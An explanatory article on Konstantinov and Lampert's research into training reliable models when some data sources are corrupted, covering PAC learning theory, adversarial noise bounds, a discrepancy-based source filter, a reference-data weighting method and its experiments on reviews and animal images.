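# Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert on learning from untrusted data sources

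## What goes wrong when some of the training data cannot be trusted?

Machine-learning models learn from examples, which often come from many outside providers, such as hospitals, laboratories, websites and paid crowd workers. Some providers make mistakes and a few may cheat. The machine-learning researchers Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert studied how to train a reliable model from such data. In their two main papers on the subject, from 2019 and 2020, they treat each provider as a *source*, a party whose examples arrive together as one labelled group. A *corrupted source* is one whose data are wrong, irrelevant or deliberately manipulated.

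Hospitals can supply faulty training data without any malice. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a brain tumour, on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. They used federated learning, in which each site keeps its own scans and sends only updates to a shared model, so nobody at the centre could inspect the images. One participant, Site 48, had supplied erroneous outlines. The team could catch gross labelling errors during training because they lowered the shared model's overall score. It found subtler errors only afterwards, when it looked for sites where the model scored unusually low. The shared model showed no visible harm, but Site 48 was only one of the 71 sources.

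Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT imaging*, had a similar experience with heart scans from eight German university hospitals. In some of the data, two landmarks on the membranous septum, a thin part of the heart's inner wall, had swapped labels. The researchers could not inspect the scans either, but they found the swap by comparing the landmarks' relative positions across hospitals.

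Paid workers may submit bad data deliberately. Futurism, citing internal documents that *Inc.* obtained, reported that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI with gibberish and wrong information, and that many were paid for it. Scale AI, which sells labelled data, disputes the story. Its spokesperson said, in a statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

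### The authors and the two papers

Konstantinov studied mathematics and statistics at Oxford. In 2017 he joined IST Austria, a research institute in Klosterneuburg, where he completed his doctorate in Lampert's group. He then held a fellowship at the ETH AI Center and now leads the machine learning group at INSAIT, an institute in Sofia. His thesis lists who did what in each paper.

In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) proposed a practical method that compares each source with a small set of examples known to be clean and gives less weight to sources that look different. In their experiments, the method beat both training on all the data and training on the clean examples alone. Konstantinov formulated the problem, proved the theorems and ran the experiments, while Lampert advised on proof techniques and experimental design and did much of the editing.

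Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that if fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, a learner with enough data from each source can get arbitrarily close to the best available rule. Konstantinov writes in his thesis, *Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), that he proved this main result and one of the paper's two hardness theorems. He writes that Elias Frantar proved an early version of the other, Dan Alistarh contributed to the work on lower bounds, and Lampert advised throughout.

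### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a hospital wants a program that decides whether a growth on a scan is malignant. Supervised learning starts with a set of examples, pairs (x, y) of an input x (the scan) and its label y (malignant or benign). The designers also choose a *hypothesis class* H, the set of prediction rules from which the learner picks one. H might contain every rule of the form "malignant if wider than t millimetres", or every setting of a large neural network's parameters. A *loss function* ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and the simplest one equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

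What counts is how the rule does on future patients. The theory therefore assumes that all examples, past and future, come independently from one probability distribution D. The *risk* of a rule h is its expected loss on a new example:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Under the simple loss, this is the probability of a mistake. The learner cannot compute it because D is unknown, but it can compute the average loss on its n training examples, written R̂(h). *Empirical risk minimisation* means picking the rule with the smallest average loss.

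The winner may owe its score to luck. For any single rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings the measured loss close to the risk, but the learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, and a large class gives it many chances to find one that happens to fit. The remedy is *uniform convergence*, the property that with enough data every rule in the class has a measured loss close to its risk at the same time. Say the gap is at most ε/2 for all rules. Then the chosen rule ĥ and the best rule h* satisfy

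R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the smallest measured loss of any rule in the class. So the *excess risk*, how much the risk of ĥ exceeds that of the best rule in the class, is at most ε.

*PAC learning* requires this kind of guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the idea goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if some learner, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, has excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once it has seen a certain number of examples, where that number does not depend on D.

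Richer classes of rules need more examples for this. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the millimetre rules, since no such rule can call a small growth malignant and a larger one benign. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit random noise on data from the given distribution. For yes-or-no rules of VC dimension d, the gap between measured loss and risk shrinks roughly like √(d/n), where n is the number of examples, so a hundred times more data cuts the gap to about a tenth.

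### One dataset: a floor that more data cannot lower

All of that assumes that every example comes from D. To study what happens when some examples don't, learning theorists imagine an *adversary*, an opponent with unlimited computing power who knows the distribution, the true rule and the learner's algorithm. Konstantinov argues that this approach, though it can look overly pessimistic, is useful because a guarantee against such an opponent also covers data problems that nobody foresaw, including those caused by a careless hospital.

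In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li studied an adversary who gains control of each training example independently with probability α and can replace it with anything. They proved that a learner can reach error ε only if α is below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), which is about 11.1 per cent when α = 0.1.

Their proof constructs two scenarios that the learner cannot tell apart. A simplified version needs only one kind of scan, x\*, which makes up one ninth of the clean data. The scenarios differ only in that x\* is malignant in the first and benign in the second. Out of 1,000 examples, about 900 stay clean, and about 100 of those show x\* with its true label. The adversary turns the remaining 100 into copies of x\* with the false label. In both scenarios, the data then contain about 100 copies marked malignant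 and 100 marked benign. Whichever label the learner's rule gives to x\*, it is wrong in one of the scenarios, where it misclassifies one ninth of all future patients. More data do not help, because the false labels increase as fast as the true ones, and a million examples would contain about 100,000 of each.

In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999; journal version 2002), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz also let the adversary see the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace, still a share α on average. This raises the error floor to 2α, which is 20 per cent at α = 0.1. Suppose x\* makes up one fifth of all cases, so that 200 of the 1,000 examples show it. The adversary can use its 100 replacements to flip the labels on exactly half of these, leaving the learner unable to tell which label is correct. The adversary of Kearns and Li cannot do this, because its 100 examples fall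 at random and only about 20 of them show x\*. Even if it turns all 100 into false copies of x\*, about 180 true ones remain, so the majority label is still correct.

Random errors do far less damage. If labellers get each label wrong with probability 0.1, about 180 of those 200 copies keep the right label, and each further batch makes the majority clearer. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) makes the same distinction between "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, and adversarial noise. The swapped heart landmarks fall between the two, because they may have been accidental, but the errors all go in the same direction and so do not average out.

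Both classic floors apply to deterministic rules, which must always give x\* the same label. A rule that chooses between the two labels for x\* at random, with equal probability, is wrong only half the time in either world. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that randomised rules can halve the floor of Kearns and Li, to about 5.6 per cent at α = 0.1, and lower the 2α floor to 1.5α, or 15 per cent. If the learner also knows the distribution of the inputs, or has a large enough clean sample of unlabelled inputs, the second floor falls to α. Blanc also points out that the classic argument depends on one input appearing repeatedly. When no input does, deterministic rules can match randomised ones. The guaranteed error does not go to zero in any of these cases as the data grow.

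### What changes when the data arrive in groups

Suppose the same 1,000 examples come from N = 10 hospitals with m = 100 examples each, and k = 9 of the hospitals are clean. The corrupted share is again α = (N − k)/N = 0.1, but α is now a share of sources rather than examples. In the version of the Kearns and Li tie where x\* is malignant, the nine clean hospitals each send about 11 copies of x\* marked malignant, and the tenth sends 100 copies marked benign. The pooled labels are still tied at 100 to 100. But when the labels are grouped by hospital, nine hospitals mark x\* malignant and one marks it benign, and that hospital's data looks different from all the others'.

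The adversary can change the data in the sources it controls however it likes, but it cannot alter the other sources, and each of those is an uncorrupted sample from D. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner loses this advantage if it merges all the sources at the start.

A competent adversary would be less crude than the tenth hospital, and clean hospitals also differ by chance: one that should send 11 copies of x\* may well send 8 or 14. The learner needs a way to measure how far apart two datasets are. Konstantinov and Lampert use the *discrepancy*, which they take from earlier work by Mohri and Medina. For two datasets S₁ and S₂ it is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between a rule's average loss on one and its average loss on the other:

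d(S₁, S₂) = max over h in H of |R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h)|.

The same formula with risks in place of measured losses gives the discrepancy between two distributions.

In a toy example, hospital A sends data on five growths, measuring 5, 8, 12, 15 and 25 mm, and labels the first two benign and the other three malignant. Hospital B sends data on growths of 6, 9, 13, 16 and 24 mm, and labels the 9 and 24 mm growths malignant and the rest benign. The hypothesis class contains three rules.

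| Rule | Loss on A | Loss on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant if wider than 10 mm | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Malignant if wider than 20 mm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always malignant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The discrepancy is 0.6 because the first rule makes no errors on A but gets three of B's five cases wrong. Removing that rule from the class lowers the discrepancy to 0.2, even though the labels stay the same.

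Konstantinov and Lampert chose discrepancy mainly because it depends on the class. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each possible example. Hospitals A and B have no growths of the same width, so a direct calculation from their counts gives an infinite divergence, and would even if B had labelled every case correctly. Konstantinov and Lampert object that such measures are hard to estimate from finite data and too strict, since they ignore what the learner is trying to do. Most also give no guarantee about the learned rule. Discrepancy does give one. If two distributions are 0.05 apart, a rule with a risk of 10 per cent on one has a risk of at most 15 per cent on the other.

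The discrepancy can also be estimated from samples, using uniform convergence. If every rule's measured loss lies within s of its risk on both datasets, the measured discrepancy lies within 2s of the true one. Two clean sources share the distribution D, so their true discrepancy is zero and their measured one is at most 2s. With five scans per hospital, s is large, and even a measured discrepancy of 0.6 is little evidence that two hospitals' distributions differ. As m grows, s shrinks towards zero, so a corrupted source can differ less and less from the clean ones without being detectable.

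## Can a learner succeed when an adversary controls some of the sources?

A learner can succeed as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupted and each source supplies enough examples. Konstantinov and colleagues proved this in 2020 for every hypothesis class with uniform convergence. Their learner needs no trusted data and doesn't have to know how many sources are corrupted. The result assumes that all clean sources draw their examples from the same distribution.

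### Two kinds of adversary

In the 2020 paper, each of N sources first draws m clean examples. An adversary then sees all the data, replaces the data in up to N − k sources with anything it likes, and passes all the sources to the learner in no particular order. It knows as much as the adversaries in the single-dataset theory, and it can coordinate the sources it controls.

A *fixed-set adversary* can corrupt only the sources it controlled before anyone collected data, like a hacker who has broken into two hospitals. A *flexible-set adversary* sees all the data first and then chooses which N − k sources to corrupt. Both are whole-source versions of the adversaries that Kearns and Li, and Bshouty and colleagues, studied for single examples.

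An adversary can do damage by choosing which sources to corrupt. Suppose a rare tumour appears in the data of only two hospitals out of ten. A flexible-set adversary that can control two sources can take over those two hospitals and remove the tumour from the training data. A fixed-set adversary can do this only if the pair it already controls is the right one of the 45 possible pairs.

The learner must first commit to a single algorithm, and that algorithm must work for every distribution, every share of corrupted sources below one half, and every adversary of the given kind.

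### How the filter works

Konstantinov and colleagues' learner filters the data, then trains in the ordinary way. The quantity s(n) bounds the gap between measured loss and risk on n clean examples for all rules in the class at once, except with some small probability. The learner has three steps.

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep a source if its discrepancy from at least N/2 other sources (rounded down) is no more than 2s(m).
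3. Pool the data of all the sources kept and pick the rule with the smallest average loss.

The threshold 2s(m) is the most that two clean sources should differ through chance alone. In the exact version, s can vary from source to source, so the threshold for a pair is the sum of the two sources' values of s, each with a failure probability of δ/(2N).

Suppose an adversary corrupts two of ten hospitals, and a hospital is kept if at least five others are within the threshold. Each of the eight clean hospitals has the other seven within the threshold, and the adversary cannot change this because it cannot alter clean data. All eight are therefore kept.

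A corrupted hospital needs five neighbours too. The other corrupted hospital can serve as one of them, but the remaining four must be clean, and the proof needs only one. Call the surviving corrupted source i and its clean neighbour j. Then for every rule h in the class,

|R̂ᵢ(h) − R(h)| ≤ |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| + |R̂ⱼ(h) − R(h)| ≤ 2s(m) + s(m) = 3s(m).

The adversary can therefore get manipulated data past the filter, but only data that misstate the risk of any rule by at most 3s(m). In the pooled data, the clean sources contribute an error of at most s(km). The corrupted ones make up at most a share α of the pool and add at most 3αs(m). Choosing the rule with the smallest measured loss doubles the total, as it does in ordinary empirical risk minimisation. This gives Theorem 1 for the fixed-set adversary: with probability at least 1 − δ,

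excess risk ≤ 2s(km) + 6α s(m).

Both terms go to zero as m grows, even if N stays at ten.

The argument fails once half of the sources are corrupted. Five hospitals could then send data with every label reversed, and the learner could not tell which of two equal groups is clean. Konstantinov notes that known methods for this case need something extra, such as a small set of trusted data or permission to return several candidate rules.

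### How fast the error falls

For many common classes, s(n) shrinks like 1/√n. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk against a fixed-set adversary is then at most

1/√(km) + α/√m.

The first term is the rate for learning from all the clean data when the learner knows which data is clean. The second is the rate for learning from a single source, multiplied by the corrupted share α. If every source is clean, α is zero and the bound becomes 1/√(Nm), the usual rate for Nm examples. Since the filter doesn't use α, a learner can run it as a precaution without worsening the rate if no source is corrupted.

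For small α the sum is well below 1/√m, the rate for one clean source. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that an honest party gains from sharing data even when some of the others are malicious. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a hospital on its own needs 10,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01. In a group of ten hospitals, two of them corrupted, each needs about 3,100. Enlarging the group lowers this number further, but never below 400 if a fifth of the members are corrupted.

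Against the flexible-set adversary the bound is weaker:

1/√(km) + α^(1/4)/√m.

The adversary can now pick the k sources whose clean data happen to be most misleading and leave only those unchanged. The proof therefore has to cover every possible set of k clean sources at once, of which there are a great many when N is large. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root comes from their proof method and that the true dependence on α is milder.

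Research on distributed training had already produced similar rates. In distributed training, many machines compute updates to a shared model, and some are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything. Two 2018 papers, by Yin and colleagues and by Alistarh and colleagues, gave algorithms with an error of order 1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m. The 1/m term matters only when α is zero or tiny, and Yin and colleagues could remove it if they knew an upper limit on α.

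Konstantinov, Alistarh and their colleagues warn against inferring too much from the resemblance. The Byzantine algorithms are practical, but their guarantees require conditions such as a convex or smooth loss, which large neural networks generally do not meet. The 2020 theorem requires only uniform convergence, but it does not account for how much computation the learner needs. Computing each discrepancy in the filter requires a search through the whole hypothesis class.

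### Why the learner must keep the sources apart

Theorem 2 shows that a learner cannot succeed by instead merging all the data and applying a robust method designed for a single dataset. For any class that is not trivially small, some distribution and fixed-set adversary push the error of such a learner above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20, however large N and m are, even though the class contains a perfect rule.

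The proof creates the same kind of tie between true and false labels as in the single-dataset case. It uses two inputs, a common x₁ and a rarer x₂, and two rules that agree on x₁ but disagree on x₂. The rarer input has probability α/(2(1 − α)), which is 12.5 per cent when α = 0.2. Eight clean hospitals with 10,000 scans each would then together hold about 10,000 copies of x₂. The adversary controls another 20,000 scans, so it can match each of these copies with a falsely labelled one and fill the rest with correctly labelled copies of x₁.

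For at least one of the two possible labels, a learner that merges the data then gets x₂ wrong at least half the time, and each mistake affects 12.5 per cent of future patients. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that the adversary can cause an error of about 3.1 per cent with a probability of one in twenty, because it must also hold for very small datasets.

The same attack fails against the filter. The attack fills one corrupted hospital's dataset almost entirely with false copies, so the true rule has a loss near 1 there and 0 at every clean hospital, and the filter discards the corrupted dataset.

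The adversary in this proof cannot pick individual examples from anywhere in the data, yet it still defeats every learner that merges the sources. That restriction alone therefore does not explain why multi-source learning succeeds.

### Why more sources are not enough

Theorem 3 applies to every learner, including those that keep the sources apart. Even when the class contains a perfect rule, there are a distribution and a fixed-set adversary for which the learner's error exceeds α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20. The number of sources does not appear in this bound.

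In an example with 1,000 hospitals and ten scans at each, an adversary controls 200 of the hospitals. The proof again uses a common input x₁ and a rare input x₂, but x₂ now has probability α/(2m), which is 1 per cent. About 76 of the 800 clean hospitals will have x₂ among their scans. The adversary copies the data from each of these into one of its own hospitals, changing only the label on x₂. Its remaining hospitals contain only correctly labelled copies of x₁.

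The learner sees about 76 hospitals that call x₂ malignant and, for each one, an otherwise identical hospital that calls it benign. It cannot tell from the data which hospital in each pair is the original. Even a million hospitals would not help, because the number of corrupted hospitals would grow with the number of clean ones, and every hospital with x₂ would still have a counterpart that gives x₂ the opposite label.

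More scans per hospital help. If each hospital had 10,000 scans, an input with a probability of 1 per cent would appear in almost all 800 clean hospitals, and the adversary could not produce that many twins. It would have to use a much rarer input, and a mistake on that input would add much less to the learner's error. Adding sources also helps if the number of corrupted ones stays fixed, because α then shrinks like 1/N.

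This left a gap between the error the filter achieves and the error proved unavoidable. The extra error from corruption was of order α/√m in the upper bound and α/m in the lower bound. At m = 10,000, these differ by a factor of 100.

Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, approached the same problem through research on estimating distributions. According to Konstantinov's thesis, they showed how to adapt an earlier result by Qiao and Valiant to get a lower bound of order √(d/(Nm)) + α/√m, where d is the VC dimension. This essentially closes the gap by showing that the larger figure is the right one.

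An example with noisy labels shows where α/√m comes from. Suppose half of all scans of a certain kind are malignant. In a clean hospital with 10,000 such scans, chance typically moves the malignant share by half a percentage point. An adversary can shift the share in its own hospitals by that much without making them stand out. If it shifts a fifth of all hospitals in the same direction, the overall share moves by a tenth of a percentage point. Adding hospitals does not reduce this error if a fifth of the new ones are shifted too.

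Jain and Orlitsky also designed a different filter, which compares how often each of many possible events occurs in each source with the median across all sources. It then deletes sources at random and is more likely to delete those far from the median. Each deleted source is corrupted with probability at least 0.95. The resulting excess risk is of order α√(log(1/α)/m), close to the lower bound.

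Jain and Orlitsky's method, however, requires α as an input and at least on the order of d/α² sources, up to logarithmic factors. The 2020 theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues has neither requirement. Jain and Orlitsky's method is not computationally efficient in general either, although they gave a polynomial-time version for rules that label a number "yes" when it falls in one of a limited number of intervals.

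Differences between sources can make learning hard even without an adversary. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies N tasks that have different distributions but share the same best rule. Konstantinov reports its finding that no learner can approach the best possible risk by adding tasks if the number of examples per task stays constant and the learner knows nothing else about how the tasks are related. This failure is similar to the one the adversary causes in Theorem 3.

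Corrupted sources do more harm when the clean sources also differ from one another. As Konstantinov and colleagues recount, Qiao proved in 2018 that if clean sources agree on the labels but see different kinds of inputs, a learner can still find a good rule for each source but cannot robustly find a single rule for all of them. Theorem 1 therefore depends heavily on its assumption that clean sources share one distribution, which real hospitals don't, because they see different patients.

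### Ten hospitals in numbers

The 2020 paper gives rates and constants but no worked example, so the figures below are an independent calculation from its formulas for N = 10 hospitals with m = 10,000 examples each and δ = 0.05. The middle column leaves out all constants and logarithms. The last column includes them but leaves out the Rademacher complexities, which depend on the hypothesis class.

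| Training data | Rate without constants | Proved bound, without complexity terms |
|---|---|---|
| One clean hospital alone | 0.0100 | 0.081 |
| Ten hospitals, one corrupted, fixed-set | 0.0043 | 0.063 |
| Ten hospitals, two corrupted, fixed-set | 0.0055 | 0.097 |
| Ten hospitals, two corrupted, flexible-set | 0.0102 | 0.109 |

Judging by the rate, pooling nearly halves the error with two corrupted hospitals and a fixed-set adversary. The proved bound does not show this benefit, because it is 0.097 and a clean hospital can guarantee 0.081 by itself. The bound is this high mainly because of the term for corrupted sources, which has a constant of 18 and accounts for about two thirds of the total. For classes whose complexity falls like 1/√n, the omitted terms barely affect the comparison, because they are within 5 per cent of each other. Larger hospitals would not change the order either,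 because every figure in the table falls at about the same speed as m grows.

When the corrupted share is smaller, at one hospital in ten, even the full bound favours pooling. The claim that honest parties gain from sharing is therefore proved for small α, but at α = 0.2 only the rates support it.

The last row supports the authors' suspicion about the fourth root. Applying Theorem 1 directly to the 45 possible pairs of corrupted hospitals raises the bound only from 0.097 to 0.109, whereas the rate implies that a flexible-set adversary eliminates the whole advantage of pooling.

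### Why the filter rarely works in practice

Elias Frantar initially worked on testing the filter experimentally, according to the thesis, but the 2020 paper contains no experiments. In the thesis, Konstantinov calls the filter "by and large impractical for real-world tasks". Its thresholds come from worst-case bounds and are often so loose that it misses malicious sources unless each source supplies a prohibitively large number of examples. It also needs all the data in one place, which privacy rules or limits on data transfer may prevent.

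With N = 60 sources, m = 500 examples each and δ = 0.05, for example, the threshold is about 0.55 before adding anything for the complexity of the class. This is loose, because a discrepancy under the simple loss cannot exceed 1. A source could make some rule look 50 percentage points better or worse than it is and still count as close to the clean sources. Reducing this part of the threshold to 0.1 would take about 15,000 examples per source.

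The complexity term raises the threshold further. Under the general bound on Rademacher complexity in Konstantinov's thesis, a class of VC dimension 2 is enough to push the threshold just over 1, so the filter keeps every source, whatever it contains. Theorem 1 still holds, but with a fifth of the sources corrupted it guarantees only that the excess risk is at most about 0.75, a weaker guarantee than tossing a coin for each patient would give.

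## How does a small trusted dataset help in practice?

In 2019, a year before the filter, Konstantinov and Lampert published a method that also needs a small *reference dataset* of examples the learner knows are clean. Konstantinov argues in his thesis that getting such a dataset is often realistic. For example, a hospital can ask a trusted professional to label a limited number of X-rays, even if one expert could never label enough to train a model.

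In return, the method drops the 2020 theorem's assumptions that clean sources share one distribution and outnumber corrupted ones. Each source i has its own distribution, which may be close to the target distribution or far from it. The reference examples come from the target distribution. The learner gives each source a weight wᵢ, which can be zero, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the rule ĥ with the smallest weighted average loss.

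### The bound behind the method

Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper limits the risk of ĥ on the target distribution, written R_T. If no single loss exceeds 1, then for any fixed weights, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h\*) + 4 Σ wᵢCᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ + 6√(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

R_T(h\*) is the risk of the best rule in the class, which doesn't depend on the weights. Cᵢ is the Rademacher complexity of the class on source i, and dᵢ is the discrepancy between source i and the target, so putting weight on a dissimilar source raises the bound.

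The last term accounts for chance in the sampling and grows when the weight is concentrated on few examples. With three sources of 100 examples each, √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ) is 1/√300 if the sources are weighted equally and 1/√100 if one source gets all the weight. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) relates the same quantity to an effective sample size, which is 300 in the first case and 100 in the second.

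Konstantinov and Lampert ignore the complexity term when they choose the weights, because they expect Cᵢ to be similar for all sources. The term is also larger than it needs to be, because it is an average over sources and does not shrink as more are added. Awasthi and colleagues use a single complexity term for all the weighted examples, and for classes of finite VC dimension that term shrinks about as fast as the sampling term.

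### Choosing the weights

That leaves two terms that depend on the weights. The learner measures each discrepancy dᵢ between source i and the reference dataset, then chooses the weights that minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The number λ sets how much a source's size counts relative to its similarity to the reference dataset. When λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source most like the reference dataset. When λ is very large, each source gets weight in proportion to its size, which amounts to merging all the data. The learner picks λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one whose rule best predicts reference examples held back from training.

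Suppose three sources have 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. At λ = 1, equal weights give a total of about 0.32, and putting all the weight on one of the first two sources gives 0.20. The best weights are ½, ½ and 0, which give about 0.17. The third source gets no weight until λ exceeds about 7.1. At λ = 20, it gets 0.24 and the others get 0.38 each.

In the general solution, a source's weight is proportional to mᵢ(c − dᵢ) if its discrepancy dᵢ is below a cut-off c, and zero otherwise. The cut-off rises with λ. The 2020 filter takes its cut-off from a worst-case bound, and the 2019 bound is no tighter. With weights of ½, ½ and 0 and δ = 0.05, the 2019 bound's discrepancy and sampling terms alone total about 0.83. The 2019 method works better in practice because it uses only the form of the bound and chooses the cut-off using the reference data.

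The learner can also train on the reference dataset by treating it as one more source, with a discrepancy of zero from itself. If the reference dataset also has 100 examples, its weight in the example is 1 at λ = 1. At λ = 2 its weight is 0.54, the two similar sources have weights of 0.23 each, and the third source's weight is still zero.

### Measuring discrepancy by flipping labels

For yes-or-no labels, Konstantinov and Lampert turn the search for the largest difference in loss into an ordinary training problem. They flip every label in the source, merge it with the reference dataset, and train a classifier on the result, giving each dataset the same total weight. If the two datasets originally agreed, the flipped labels now contradict the reference labels, and no rule can fit both. If a rule does fit both, the source disagrees with the reference dataset. Provided that the class contains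 the opposite of each of its rules,

d = 1 − min over h of (error on the flipped source + error on the reference dataset).

For the toy hospitals A and B from the first section, flipping B's labels changes the 10 mm rule's loss on B from 0.6 to 0.4. The rule's loss on A is 0, so d = 1 − (0.4 + 0) = 0.6, as before.

Finding the rule with the fewest errors is hard in general, so in their experiments Konstantinov and Lampert minimise squared error instead, which a computer can do quickly. The rule found this way may not be the best one, so the measured discrepancy can be too low but never too high.

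The sources do not have to hand over their data. If the learner can share the reference dataset, each source computes its own discrepancy and sends back only that number. A dishonest source could lie about it, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to check the computation. If the reference dataset must stay private, the learner sends out a candidate rule, and the source replies with the gradient of its loss, which shows how to adjust the rule. Repeating this leads to the rule with the largest difference in loss between the source's data and the reference dataset. Either version would suit projects like the brain-tumour study of Pati and colleagues.

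### Product reviews

In the first set of experiments, the task was to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of 957 products. Nobody had tampered with the reviews, but the task was difficult because words that praise a novel may be of little use in judging a review of a USB drive.

Each product was the target in turn, with 100 of its reviews as the reference dataset and 500 for testing. The learner also had 100 labelled reviews of every other product. All the methods trained linear classifiers on the same 25 numbers per review.

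| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources (2019 method) | 0.289 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.298 |
| Reference dataset only | 0.301 |
| All data merged | 0.312 |
| Median of predicted probabilities | 0.325 |
| Geometric median of models | 0.329 |
| Component-wise median of models | 0.329 |
| Robust loss | 0.353 |

Batch normalisation here means rescaling each source's data to a common mean and spread before merging. The median methods train one model per source and combine the models or their predictions. The robust loss limits the influence of examples the model fits badly.

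The standard errors are about 0.002, so the method's lead over the others is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead is modest, at six fewer mistakes per 500 reviews than using the reference dataset alone. Merging all the data gave worse results than using only the 100 reference reviews, even though it added about 95,000 examples.

In a smaller experiment, the target was a book and the ten other sources were a mix of books and unrelated products. When most sources were books, the weighted method beat both merging the data and using the reference dataset alone. As unrelated products replaced the books, its error rose towards that of using the reference dataset alone.

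### Animal pictures with deliberate corruption

The second set of experiments used *Animals with Attributes 2*, a collection of 37,322 pictures with 85 yes-or-no attributes such as "black". A pretrained neural network turned each picture into 100 numbers, and the methods again trained linear classifiers on these. Konstantinov and Lampert split the data at random into a reference dataset of 500 pictures, 59 sources of 500 pictures each, and 7,322 test pictures.

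They then corrupted between 0 and 59 of the sources in one of six ways. Three were setting every label to 1, shuffling the labels, and shuffling the features. The other three changed the pictures by blurring them, turning 30 per cent of the pixels black or white, or swapping the red and blue channels. The 85 attributes and six corruptions give 510 comparisons with each rival method, each averaged over 100 runs.

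The table shows how many of the 510 had significantly better results with the weighted method. In the last two columns, only part of the data in each of the 50 corrupted sources was changed.

| Rival method | 10 sources | 30 sources | 50 sources | 50 sources, half changed | 50 sources, a fifth changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference dataset only | 505 | 487 | 442 | 424 | 459 |
| All data merged | 115 | 370 | 468 | 241 | 1 |
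| Median of probabilities | 47 | 336 | 504 | 272 | 28 |
| Geometric median | 32 | 338 | 504 | 254 | 20 |
| Component-wise median | 179 | 432 | 502 | 295 | 39 |
| Robust loss | 308 | 416 | 455 | 358 | 264 |
| Batch normalisation | 107 | 416 | 478 | 186 | 0 |

Nearly all the remaining comparisons were ties. With fully corrupted sources, the weighted method did significantly worse in only one comparison, against batch normalisation when 40 sources were corrupted.

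A difference between two methods counts as significant only if it exceeds the sum of their standard deviations across runs. This test is unusually strict, since with 100 runs a much smaller difference would normally be significant. The wins are therefore solid, but "never significantly worse" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a small, consistent loss would count as a tie.

The method's advantage also depends on the type of corruption. With ten of the 59 sources corrupted, it beat merging on 61 of the 85 attributes when the labels were all set to 1, but on none when the pictures were blurred. Blurring that few sources does little harm to begin with.

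When only a fifth of each corrupted source was changed, the advantage over merging almost disappeared. Even with 50 such sources, about five sixths of all the examples were clean, and the changes were not designed to cause any particular mistake. The corrupted sources were also harder to detect. If a fifth of a source comes from a bad distribution and the rest from the target, its true discrepancy is a fifth of the bad distribution's. A discrepancy of 0.6 becomes 0.12, which can arise by chance in a few hundred examples.

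The median methods did well with ten corrupted sources and badly with 50. A median is reliable only when most of the values are reliable. If 40 of 59 models come from sources with the same false labels, the middle value will usually come from one of those 40. The weighted method compares each source with the reference dataset rather than with the other sources, so it can still find nine clean sources among 50 corrupted ones. A few trusted cases would also distinguish five honest hospitals from five with reversed labels, which the filter cannot do. When all 59 sources were corrupted, the weighted method did as well as training on the reference dataset alone.

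### How far the robustness goes

Konstantinov and Lampert describe the method as robust to "arbitrary corruptions and manipulations of the data", but their theorem covers only the case where each source is a random sample from some distribution. An adversary can therefore choose the distribution but not the individual examples, which the adversary in the 2020 paper can choose.

The theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses them after seeing the data. Awasthi and colleagues note that, for this reason, their own fixed-weight bound cannot be used to choose weights. They prove another bound that holds for a range of weights at once, with a penalty that grows with the weights' distance from a reference weighting.

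For the 2019 method, the triangle inequality used for the filter closes both gaps. By definition, a rule's average loss on source i is within the measured dᵢ of its average loss on the reference dataset, however the source's data came about. The loss on the reference dataset is within s(m_T) of the true risk, where m_T is the number of reference examples. So for any weights at all,

excess risk ≤ 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ + 2s(m_T).

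This holds against an adversary who picks every example, provided that the learner computes the discrepancies exactly. But training on the reference dataset alone already guarantees 2s(m_T), so in the worst case the other sources add nothing. Any number of them can be corrupted, so the reference examples may be the only reliable ones. The evidence for using the other sources therefore comes from the experiments.

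Those experiments did not include an opponent who knew the method. Such an opponent could look for data that have a low discrepancy from the reference dataset but still push the learned rule towards a chosen mistake, or could exploit errors in how the learner approximates discrepancy.

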